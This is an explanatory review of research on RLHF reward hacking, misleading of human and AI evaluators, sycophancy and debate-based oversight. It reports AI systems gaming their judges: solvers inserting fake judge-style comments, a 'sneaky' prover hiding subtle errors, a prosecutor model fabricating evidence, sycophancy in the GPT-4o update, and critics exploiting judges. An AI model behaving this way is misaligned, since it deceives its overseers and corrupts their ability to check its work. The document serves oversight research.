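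### The original authors' reply

The critics posted their re-examination on 1 December 2025, with a reply from the original team, and later published a version in ICLR's 2026 blog track. In the reply, the team defends the experiment on grounds of intention and realism.

The original authors say they intended the flaws in the reward but not the deception. They never told the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or rewarded deception as such. They argue that many ordinary rewards, including models of human preference, can be exploited, and that using one does not mean a developer intends the result. They also consider fooling a real person different enough from fooling a reward model to call it unintended. They now describe the study as a "model organism", a system that researchers build with a particular failure in order to study it. They accept that intention is a matter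 of degree and that people may disagree about where to draw the line.

On realism, they say that popular training software often cuts long inputs short, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this even if the largest laboratories can. They withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check every answer against a long article. Other studies of scalable oversight had also given judges less information than the model.

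The argument about intention is reasonable, since nobody has shown that the team wanted the model to invent quotations. But the paper set itself a higher standard by contrasting its "standard" methods with studies that used rewards "designed to be hacked". The programming reward is hard to call standard, because it ignored everything except the two easiest tests, which was an extreme version of a known weakness of the evaluators.

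The argument about realism is weaker. The people in the experiment had only three minutes, but they had the story and could look up a quotation, so the reward model had less information than the hurried readers it was meant to represent. The ratings used to train the task-specific reward model came from people with no time limit. Developers may well truncate documents to save money, but they would not normally want to train a model on questions it cannot answer.

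Truncation also weakens one of Wen and colleagues' main findings on QuALITY, that correctness stayed flat despite training. If the model usually lacked the information to answer, and the reward model could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, correctness had little chance of rising. The model trained on true correctness did improve, so there must have been something to learn, either from the shortened stories or from the wording of the questions and options. But the imperfect rewards provided almost no signal for learning it.

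### Did truncation cause the reward hacking?

Chandna and colleagues write in their summary that the two information problems were "entirely" responsible for the reward hacking in their simulations, but their runs do not support this.

| | Story cut short and hidden from the reward model | Full story for both models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, answers first | Reward rises, accuracy falls slightly | Not run |
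| Llama 3.1, reasons first | Accuracy stays near chance, no reward hacking | Accuracy rises from 49% to 72% |

The bottom row shows that the full story made a large difference to accuracy. But in the left-hand column, reward hacking had disappeared before the critics restored the story. The newer model or the changed instructions must have been enough to remove it, but the critics did not test them separately. They argue that the original result is fragile either way, since it depends on an old model or on a particular style of prompt. That criticism is fair, but it differs from the claim that truncation caused the problem.

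Llama 2 could not read every story in full, but the missing run could have given it several times more text than the original code did. If the model had then stopped hacking the reward, truncation would be a likely cause of the hacking.

The two runs on shortened stories may also differ less than their labels suggest. The critics define reward hacking as a rise in training reward with a fall in accuracy. In the original experiment with the general reward, accuracy fell only from about 52% to about 50% on questions with two options. In the critics' run with Llama 3.1 and shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance. A model can become more persuasive in either case. The human study measured whether people approved more wrong answers, which can happen without a fall in accuracy.

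For the same reason, the run with full stories leaves the main question open. A model that is right 72% of the time still gives 28 wrong answers in 100, and training could have made those more convincing. Approval could then overstate correctness by at most 28 points, compared with 51 at the start. Only people judging the new model's answers could show how large the gap is, and the critics did not run that part of the experiment. They argue that a model has to exploit its reward model before it can exploit people, and Wen and colleagues reason similarly. But a reward model that scores both accuracy and style can push a model to improve both.

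### What researchers can still cite

Nobody has disputed that the 35 readers and 10 students accepted more wrong outputs from these trained models than from the initial ones, and the checks on effort and on individual evaluators still support that finding. The experiment is good evidence that a model trained with a reward based on poor information can learn to fool people who have better information, even if nobody tells it to deceive.

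The QuALITY results do not show that ordinary RLHF has this effect. The 24-point rises in the false positive rate are not reliable estimates for current models, because developers usually let those models read the document. The critics think the reported effects are probably much too large. This seems likely for QuALITY, although nobody has measured by how much.

The programming result has held up better, mainly because the critics hardly tested it. Most problem descriptions fitted within the limit, and the reward could at least distinguish programs that ran correctly on easy inputs from those that did not. However, the experiment used only ten students, an artificial reward and a limit on program length that may have made the code less readable. Researchers can cite it as a single experiment that needs repeating.

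Chandna and colleagues say it is clearly true that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say such misleading has already happened in commercial systems that learned from their users' feedback. They doubt that the original experiment shows how often it happens when developers train on the judgments of paid annotators. Their own work cannot answer that either, so it is not evidence that RLHF is harmless.

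In a July 2026 paper on AI judges, Zhou cites the original experiment for the general claim that RLHF teaches models to mislead human evaluators. That claim is broader than the experiment can now support. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (September 2026), which studies whether models disclose their failures, lists the re-examination among its references.

### Later evidence from people

No one appears to have repeated the human study with models that could read the whole story. One obstacle is the computing and labor required. Each of the critics' runs took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, and the original evaluations took people 150 hours.

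The closest later study, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), looked at shopping advice. It trained two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using another language model as the customer. One version learned from ratings the simulated customer gave right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the customer found out whether the product met its needs.

Two hundred people then each used one of the two versions. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could ask the chatbot about products whose features they could not see. They decided whether to buy, rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and then rated the chatbot again. A purchase that did not meet the requirement scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1 depending on its price.

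| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted decisions | 64% | 23% |

Customers of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings did worse on average than if they had bought nothing, but a developer relying on the first ratings would have judged the two chatbots about equally good. Among users of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, first ratings had no significant correlation with the value of the decision.

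This chatbot could always see the true product details, so it could answer honestly, unlike the Llama 2 model with its shortened stories. The simulated customer could not see those details, but real customers often cannot either, so withholding information from the evaluator is easier to defend here than in the QuALITY experiment.

The study is still not a replication. People compared two trained models and never saw the model from before training, so their ratings do not show how training changed it. Liang and colleagues did track changes during training, but with simulated customers, whose satisfaction rose during training on immediate ratings while the value of their decisions fell. The study also concerns customers who learn the truth only after they buy, and the critics had already accepted that training on users' feedback can produce misleading models. Wen and colleagues set out to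 test whether the same happens with paid annotators who have the relevant document in front of them. Answering that question still requires an experiment in which the model can read the document too.

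## Other measurements of approval rising without correctness

Researchers have not settled whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to paid annotators, but they have measured similar effects with other evaluators and other kinds of training. A result for one kind of evaluator may not hold for the others, because they work under different conditions. Paid annotators follow instructions, and developers can give them time and documents. Users rate answers to their own questions, often in seconds, and may like an answer because it agrees with them. An AI judge can score every answer in a training run, which creates many chances for training to reinforce answers that exploit the judge's weaknesses.

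### A hidden answer check

The most complete measurements come from AI judges. Zhou trained a small language model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, on its own judgments, a method Zhou calls self-play. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics questions and judged them without a reference answer. Training then made answers like the accepted ones more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely.

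The test used 1,319 new questions. A program compared each final answer with the correct one, and neither the judge nor the training algorithm received the results. The program's score could rise only if more answers were correct, while the judge's could also rise if the answers became more convincing.

During training, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. The final gap between the two averaged 73.5 percentage points over three runs. But the gap was already 51 points before training, so training added only about 23.

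The wrong answers that the judge began to accept were neat, contained arithmetic mistakes, and were shorter on average than those it had accepted before. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, with the same algorithm and data, the gap changed by less than a point and accuracy rose by three. The gap had therefore widened because of the judge's verdicts, not the algorithm.

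Accuracy was low because Zhou made the model answer in a fixed format without reasoning first. Low accuracy made a large gap possible, because approval can exceed correctness by at most the share of wrong answers, 1 − accuracy.

| Model and task | Correct before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, no reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
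| 8 billion parameters, no reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| 4 billion parameters, normal reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| 4 billion parameters, factual questions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

If accuracy and approval come from the same answers, the limit is simple arithmetic and cannot fail, although Zhou describes it as falsifiable. The table uses accuracy from before training, so its limits could fail if training made the model less accurate. The more informative result is how close the gap came to the limit when the model could not reason.

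When the model reasoned normally about mathematics, the gap was only about 9 to 13 points, mostly because the model made fewer mistakes. In the table's run with normal reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training.

Larger gaps can also occur with normal reasoning if the task is hard enough. On recent programming problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote correct programs about 30% of the time, and its own verdicts overstated that rate by 27.5 points before any training. Zhou then had the judge pick the best of 16 programs for each problem. The gap grew from 20 points with a single program to 59 with 16, while the share of chosen programs that passed their tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

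Self-play raised the judge's pass rate in only three of five runs with Gemma, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google. In those three runs, it rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, with no significant change in accuracy.

### Why judges from other families made the same mistakes

A model might learn quirks that only its training judge rewards. Zhou tested for this by showing the answers to judges that weren't used in training. The table shows results from one run. Discrimination is again the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones.

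| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Discrimination, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion (the model itself) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 31.3 → 5.9 points |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 56.9% → 76.6% | 37.7 → 16.5 points |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48.0% → 56.8% | 27.0 → 8.2 points |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 76.4% → 91.8% | 20.7 → 5.1 points |
| Small Qwen, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 43.8% → 55.2% | 31.1 → 8.6 points |

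Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training. Llama also accepted fewer right answers, down from 75% to 65%, which accounts for more than half of its decline in distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Zhou's explanation is that judges without a reference answer all respond to how plausible an answer looks, so training that makes a wrong answer more plausible to one judge probably makes it more plausible to the others. Combining their verdicts cannot fix this if more acceptances always make overall acceptance more likely, because the combined verdict then also favours plausible answers.

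The panel's results only partly support this. If the three judges had made their mistakes independently, all three would have accepted 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918, or 47%, of the wrong answers after training. They accepted 55%, so their tendency to err on the same answers added eight points. Most of the panel's failure came from individual judges accepting too many wrong answers.

Training against the whole panel did not help either. Afterward, the panel accepted 73% of the model's wrong answers, up from 41%, and a larger Qwen judge outside the panel accepted 85%, up from 56%.

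### Committing to an answer first

When the judge had to commit to its own answer before grading the submitted one, its false positive rate fell to 1.2% on a sample of 128 questions, even though it could still see the submitted answer. When it was only told to solve each problem itself and reject the submitted answer if unsure, it accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers on the same sample.

A judge that solves each problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate. Since this judge could solve 93% of the problems, independent work would have kept its false positive rate to 7% or less. The actual rate was 71.9%, which means its supposed recalculations must have depended heavily on the answer it was judging.

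In another experiment, Zhou had the judge solve each problem without seeing the model's answer, and rewarded the model when the two answers agreed. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The model's accuracy did not improve, but training no longer taught it to produce wrong answers that the judge would accept.

The remedy works only if the judge can do the task. In the main experiment, the judge was far better at the problems than the model it supervised, which was not allowed to reason. Researchers are concerned about the opposite case, where the model is more capable than the judge. On the programming problems, committing to a solution first lowered the 8-billion-parameter judge's gap from 38 points to 23, but raised the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's gap from 59 to 64 because most of the smaller judge's solutions were wrong.

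Part of the benefit may also come from letting the judge write more. In the Gemma experiment, the ordinary judge could write only 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problem first could write 2,048. The method also needs a final answer that a program can match, which an essay or research plan does not have. All of Zhou's evaluators were small AI models, so it is unknown whether people would be harder to fool if they wrote down their own answer first.

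### People checking solutions written for a small verifier

An older experiment at OpenAI did use people. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained models from the GPT-4 family to write solutions to school mathematics problems. A smaller model, the verifier, estimated whether each solution was correct. In the main training run, the verifier had been pretrained with about a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain the larger model.

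Each round began by training the verifier on right and wrong solutions. The larger model then trained under two instructions, one for a "helpful" role and one for a "sneaky" role. It received the highest reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect solutions in the sneaky role. The next verifier trained partly on these solutions, so its training data included the tricks that had worked on the previous one.

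In the main study, 75 people judged equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, with up to 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. Kirchner and colleagues excluded four people who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgments. Over successive rounds, people judged the helpful model's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, people judged its solutions about as well as the original model's, and it solved more problems than the original had.

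A model trained only for correct answers solved even more problems, but people became slower and less accurate at judging its work. Its solutions grew longer, tried several approaches to each problem, and eventually became almost unreadable while still reaching the right answer. The training did not reward persuasion, and people found the solutions harder to evaluate simply because nothing in the training favoured clear explanations.

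The evidence on the sneaky model is much weaker. In a pilot study, ten people had a minute to judge each solution, and their accuracy fell as training progressed. Early sneaky solutions often contained obvious nonsense, while later ones could contain just one subtle error. One later solution divided 1,150 square feet of wall by the 400 that a gallon of paint covers and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it called for four gallons instead of three.

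The ten people saw the rounds in order over about a month, so tiredness may have lowered their accuracy on later rounds, though practice would have raised it. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. The pilot also included a model rewarded only for the verifier's approval, which is closer to ordinary RLHF, and people's accuracy did not change significantly for that model. Accuracy declined only for a model instructed to introduce a subtle flaw, so the pilot does not show that misleading behaviour arises without such instructions.

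### How preference training can increase agreement with false beliefs

A model can win approval by agreeing with a user's false belief. Researchers call this sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training makes it more common.

They treat RLHF as reweighting the answers a model already gives. Each answer's probability is multiplied by *e* to the power β*r*, where *r* is its reward and β is the strength of the optimization. The results are then rescaled to add up to 1. For a given question, the share of answers that agree with the false belief changes by

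*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*,

where *p* is that share before training, *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average multipliers for agreeing and correcting answers, and *Z* is the average multiplier for all answers.

If a model agrees 20% of the time, agreeing answers earn a reward of 1, correcting answers earn 0, and β is 1, training raises agreement to about 40%. Under the same conditions, a model that agreed only 1% of the time would rise to less than 3%, because it gives few agreeing answers for training to amplify. When optimization is weak, agreement rises if agreeing answers earn more on average than correcting ones, and falls if they earn less. Under strong optimization, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can raise agreement even if correcting answers earn more on average.

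Rewards are learned from people's choices, but the kind of answer that wins the most votes doesn't always earn the highest average reward. Suppose that in nine of ten comparisons, 60% of people prefer the agreeing answer, and in the tenth, 99% prefer the correction. Agreement wins 54% of the votes overall, yet the usual reward model gives the correcting answers a higher average reward, because the one lopsided comparison outweighs the nine close ones. Preference labels also don't record why an answer won. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) demonstrated that training can therefore amplify a trait that only happens to accompany good answers.

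Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers earned a higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of the questions. When they sampled more answers and picked the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. This suggests that preference training can reduce sycophancy on many questions while increasing it on a large minority.

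They also suspect that feedback is more biased when the person who asked the question rates the answers, because that person is more likely than an independent annotator to share the misconception. They have not tested this, but if they are right, training on users' ratings should produce more sycophancy than training on paid annotators' ratings.

### Users' ratings and the GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because it was too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI wrote that May that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that it had given too much weight to short-term preferences.

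Before the release, the results of OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test that measured sycophancy, and it went ahead with the release.

The account contains no error rates, so it does not show how far approval departed from correctness. OpenAI had also made several changes at once, which makes it hard to say how much the users' ratings contributed. But the product was widely used, and the experts' unease was a better guide to the problem than the users' approval.

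### Training to persuade

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for changing a judge's mind. They used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey from 1674 to 1913. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and a larger one played the juror. After each of three exchanges, the juror reported its probability of voting to convict. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and was rewarded almost entirely for raising that probability.

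The 4-billion-parameter prosecutor raised a juror's probability of guilt, initially 10%, by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards. Its fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. For example, in an 1804 murder case that followed weeks of rumours about a ghost, it fabricated the claim that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing.

The model may not have recognized that it was making things up. Wei and colleagues asked models from different stages of training whether fabricated claims were true. Later models produced cruder fabrications but were worse at recognizing any given fabrication. Further training made them almost perfect at spotting fabrications, yet they used misaligned tactics about as often when arguing a case. Penalizing these tactics directly, with a prompt that defined acceptable and unacceptable tactics, reduced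 them by more than half, but persuasiveness then improved by only about a quarter.

Wei and colleagues explicitly rewarded persuasion, which ordinary feedback training does not do. The prosecutor always argued for conviction, whether or not the defendant was guilty, so the results measure fabrication but not whether the juror reached the right verdict. No people took part. The same AI model played the juror and, in a separate audit, identified the fabrications, so the counts depend on how accurately it identified them.

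## Whether debate and critique help weaker evaluators

If a model can learn to write convincing wrong answers, a second model may be able to help people find the errors. Researchers measure this help as the evaluator's accuracy with assistance minus accuracy without it, on questions with known answers. They also need to know the capability gap, because when assistance makes no difference, the evaluator may already have been able to do the task, or the assistant may not have been able to do it.

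Whether debate appears to help also depends on what it is compared with. If a judge scores 60% alone and 70% after hearing two AI systems argue, she has gained ten points. But if she also scores 70% after reading one model's explanation, the debate has added nothing beyond the explanation. Explanations can also do harm. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites a fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues in which AI explanations made people more efficient but led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

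### Critique: producing, recognizing and explaining

The simplest form of help is a written criticism. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained language models to summarize one aspect of a text and to point out flaws in such summaries. For example, one summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that the kingdom was in a video game. People who saw the model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. When a writer had deliberately made a summary misleading, people with the model's help found the intended flaw 50% more often.

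The result for misleading summaries is the stronger evidence because those summaries contained a known flaw. Reporting more flaws does not always lead people to a better verdict, since they can accept wrong criticisms. Assisted people took most of the flaws they reported directly from the model.

Saunders and colleagues also compared three abilities in the same model. Adding two six-digit numbers, one of their test tasks, shows the difference:

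- Generation is producing an answer, in this case the sum.
- Discrimination is recognizing whether a given sum is wrong.
- Critique is explaining the error, by naming a wrong digit and giving its correct value.

Saunders and colleagues trained each model on all the tasks together, so whatever it learned for one task should have been available for the others. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, and they generally became better at criticizing their own answers even though those answers were harder to criticize. But their ability to critique answers showed no clear trend of catching up with their ability to recognize bad ones. If a model recognizes a bad answer but cannot explain the fault, a person has to take its verdict on trust. Saunders and colleagues conclude that large models still have relevant knowledge that they do not put into words. Another possibility is that a model recognizes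 some bad answers from statistical cues and has no valid reason to give.

### Debate and consultancy

A critic can also be wrong or misleading, and the evaluator may not notice. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to have AI systems check each other. A typical experiment goes as follows:

1. Researchers choose a question with one right and one wrong answer, and assign each answer to a copy of the same model.
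2. Each copy argues for its answer.
3. In further rounds, each copy replies to the other's arguments.
4. A weaker judge, either a person or a model, reads the exchange and picks an answer.

Researchers hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute, which would give the debater with the right answer an advantage. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model, the consultant, argues for one answer without an opponent. The judge can often ask the consultant questions. Researchers usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

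That assignment largely determines how good consultancy looks. If the consultant is wrong half the time, the judge's accuracy is

½(1 − FNR) + ½(1 − FPR) = ½ + ½ × discrimination,

where discrimination is again the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones. A judge who believes the consultant 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, therefore scores exactly 50%. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on these experiments, the speaker says that an AI judge in one early study did believe the consultant about that often. Debate can beat such a baseline without being very good.

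*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes training a judge to be better calibrated and training models to debate. Debate was still the only procedure in which judges became significantly more accurate as the debaters improved. Other researchers use "open consultancy", in which the consultant argues for the answer it considers right. This is a harder baseline for debate to beat, because a judge who agrees with a good consultant will usually be right.

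### Why hiding the text creates an artificial gap

Many early experiments used QuALITY, the set of questions about long stories. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer them. In 2023, Michael and colleagues gave debaters the full story but hid it from the judge. Human judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy when the debaters were skilled humans, but not when GPT-4 debated. Zhang and colleagues attributed many of the judges' errors in consultancy to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, again hiding the text from the judge, and found that more persuasive debaters made weaker judges more accurate.

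Hiding the story from the judges creates a gap that researchers can control, but the judges in these experiments lacked information, not ability. They could have understood the story, so a debater could settle a question by quoting the right sentence. Someone judging a proof beyond her ability may already have every line in front of her, and quoting the faulty one does not help if she cannot tell that it is wrong.

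Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), compared debate and consultancy with having the judge answer the question alone. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently do better than the judge alone.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that studying judges who lack information is a poor way to learn about judges who lack ability. They tested debate on expert-level questions, including GPQA, with judges weaker than the debaters. One of the two debaters always started with the right answer, so picking a debater at random would have scored about 50%. The judges were right 49.2% of the time.

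Jiang and colleagues' alternative lets the two models look for the source of their disagreement, and either can switch to the other's answer. Accuracy rose to 62.1%. But the judge usually accepts an answer when both models agree on it, and Jiang and colleagues say in their analysis that accuracy then depends mainly on the models. The gain may therefore show only that the models can correct each other, not that the judge evaluates them better. The method also assumes that both models argue in good faith.

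### Debate with 507 people

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test with people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a paper accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, rather than hiding a text. One pair concerned US policy towards supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The false statement would seem plausible to someone who believed that such aircraft had never existed.

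Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each of which made three arguments of up to 100 words. The 507 participants were not experts, and about half in each condition began with a false belief about the general topic. Each participant chose one of the two statements, went through their assigned procedure, and chose again. Each person saw only one debate, so nobody could use what they had learned in an earlier one.

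| Procedure | Right before | Right after | Significant? (adjusted *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes (0.028) |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No (1.0) |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% | No (1.0) |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | No (0.118) |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | No (1.0) |
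| Debate, then a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | Yes (0.028) |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes (0.028) |

Debate improved people's answers but did not make them very accurate. The percentages in the first row are consistent with a rise from 38 to 53 right answers among 92 people. Random guessing would produce at least 53 right answers about 9% of the time, so the final score is not clearly better than guessing. The gain was statistically significant partly because this group started below 50%.

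The evidence that debate beats consultancy is also weaker than it looks, because the tests in the table compare each group with its own starting point rather than with the other group. After the procedures, the debate group was about nine points more accurate than the consultancy group. By a rough calculation from the group sizes, that difference is uncertain by about 15 points either way. The consultancy group also started ten points higher, which left it less room to improve.

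Accuracy was highest when Carro and colleagues simulated a vote by combining the individual answers of people who had read debates. Discussion after the debate did not significantly change accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% when people talked to each other and from 54.3% to 57.1% when they talked to two AI models.

Confidence was more informative here than in Anthropic's sandwiching experiment. Among people who were at least 75% confident after a debate, 74% were right, compared with 61% overall. People who were less confident before the debate gained about four points more than the others, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

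AI judges with no instructions about what to believe had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after debate, which was not quite significant (*p* = 0.068), and fell significantly after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. A small Gemma model fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. GPT-4o and two Gemini models did not change significantly.

Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to start from a true or a false belief. GPT-4o then gained seven points from debate and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten. Both gains were significant, so the paper's title is too broad. The judges were told to reason from the assigned belief and to give it up if the debate offered good enough reasons, so the results may partly measure how each model balances these two instructions.

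In panels of AI judges, discussion helped only when the panel was diverse. Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussing a debate, while panels of seven copies of one model did not improve. Making three copies of a model agree on an answer lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The loss came from panels in which two of the three judges were told to start from the true belief. The diverse panels also had varied demographic personas, so mixing models may not explain the whole benefit.

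The main limitation is that the questions tested factual knowledge and did not require long reasoning. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, without having experts verify them. Many of the facts were probably in the models' training data, which would explain why most AI judges started above 80% and had little to gain from a debate.

### Comparison with the better partner alone

If the only goal had been to get the right answers in this experiment, asking a model would have been better than asking people who had read a debate. Five commercial models scored between 85% and 93% before reading any debate, while people scored 57.6% after reading one.

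This is a common result when people and AI work together. The essay on doctors and AI relied on an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Simple arithmetic shows why. If *a* is again the share of answers the model gets right, an evaluator who reverses every two-option answer she rejects changes accuracy by

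(1 − *a*)(1 − FPR) − *a* × FNR.

The first term counts the wrong answers she corrects, and the second counts the right answers she spoils. If the model is right 90% of the time and she catches 60% of its mistakes but rejects 10% of its right answers, she corrects 6 answers in 100 and spoils 9. The pair scores 87%, three points below the model alone. As models improve, there are fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil, so evaluators must become more careful just to avoid lowering accuracy.

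The 106 experiments don't settle whether debate is useful for oversight, because an overseer needs to find a model's mistakes even if the model is usually right. Someone who always accepts the model's answer is as accurate as the model but finds none of its mistakes. An improvement over the unaided evaluator therefore matters for oversight even when the evaluator and model together do worse than the model alone. For a doctor choosing a diagnosis, it matters more whether the doctor and model together do better than whichever is more accurate alone.

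### When a critic helps a weaker model judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues investigated why debate helps some judges and not others. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and the judge always saw the full problem. One model proposed an answer and argued for it. Another copy of the same model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree, and the judge then decided whether the answer was right. They compared debate with open consultancy, which used the same proposed answer but no critic.

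Macro-F1, the metric used to score the judges, gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly even when most answers are right.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Solved alone (proposer, judge) | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points |
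| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

The first row's gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, false positive rates fell by 7 to 10 points, while judges rejected right answers about as often as before. False positives, in which a judge accepts a wrong answer, matter most in training because a model rewarded for a wrong answer learns to produce more like it.

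The benefit depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The critics in the last two rows were about as good at this as their judges, so their critiques added little. The difference in problem-solving ability does not explain the pattern, since the larger Qwen pair was 8.5 points apart and benefited, while the smaller Qwen pair was 13.2 points apart and did not.

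Those two judges also mostly stopped checking the work themselves. Elasky and colleagues reviewed cases in which the judge had reached the right verdict. Without a critic, the gpt-oss judge had worked through the problem in 67% to 82% of them. With a critic, it did so in 16% to 31%; in the rest, it mostly summarized what the two sides had said. In the three pairings that benefited, judges kept checking the work.

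The study had only five pairings, and the weak critic and the passive judge always appeared together, so it cannot show whether the critic's weakness or the judge's passivity matters more. It also tested critics that gave their honest view, whereas a critic assigned to win might mislead the judge. Still, it suggests that before relying on debate, developers could with little effort compare the critic's verdicts with the judge's on problems with known answers.

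A single criticism produced nearly all of the gain. When the researchers removed the later rebuttals, the judges that had benefited gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. More computing power alone does not explain the gain, since on the programming problems a second consultant arguing for its own answer did not make up for the missing critic.

### Training a model against a critic

Better verdicts on existing answers may not lead to better training, because the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested this by training a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge.

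The same model learned to write a solution as the solver and a short criticism of it as the critic. The judge then gave eight verdicts. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy rose and then fell. The solver learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its outputs contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

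With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. Avoiding a collapse in accuracy is more useful than the small two-point gain in the peak, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

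But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. When its criticisms had no length limit, it wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to cap criticisms at 50 to 150 words, which may also have kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. They think debate training will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

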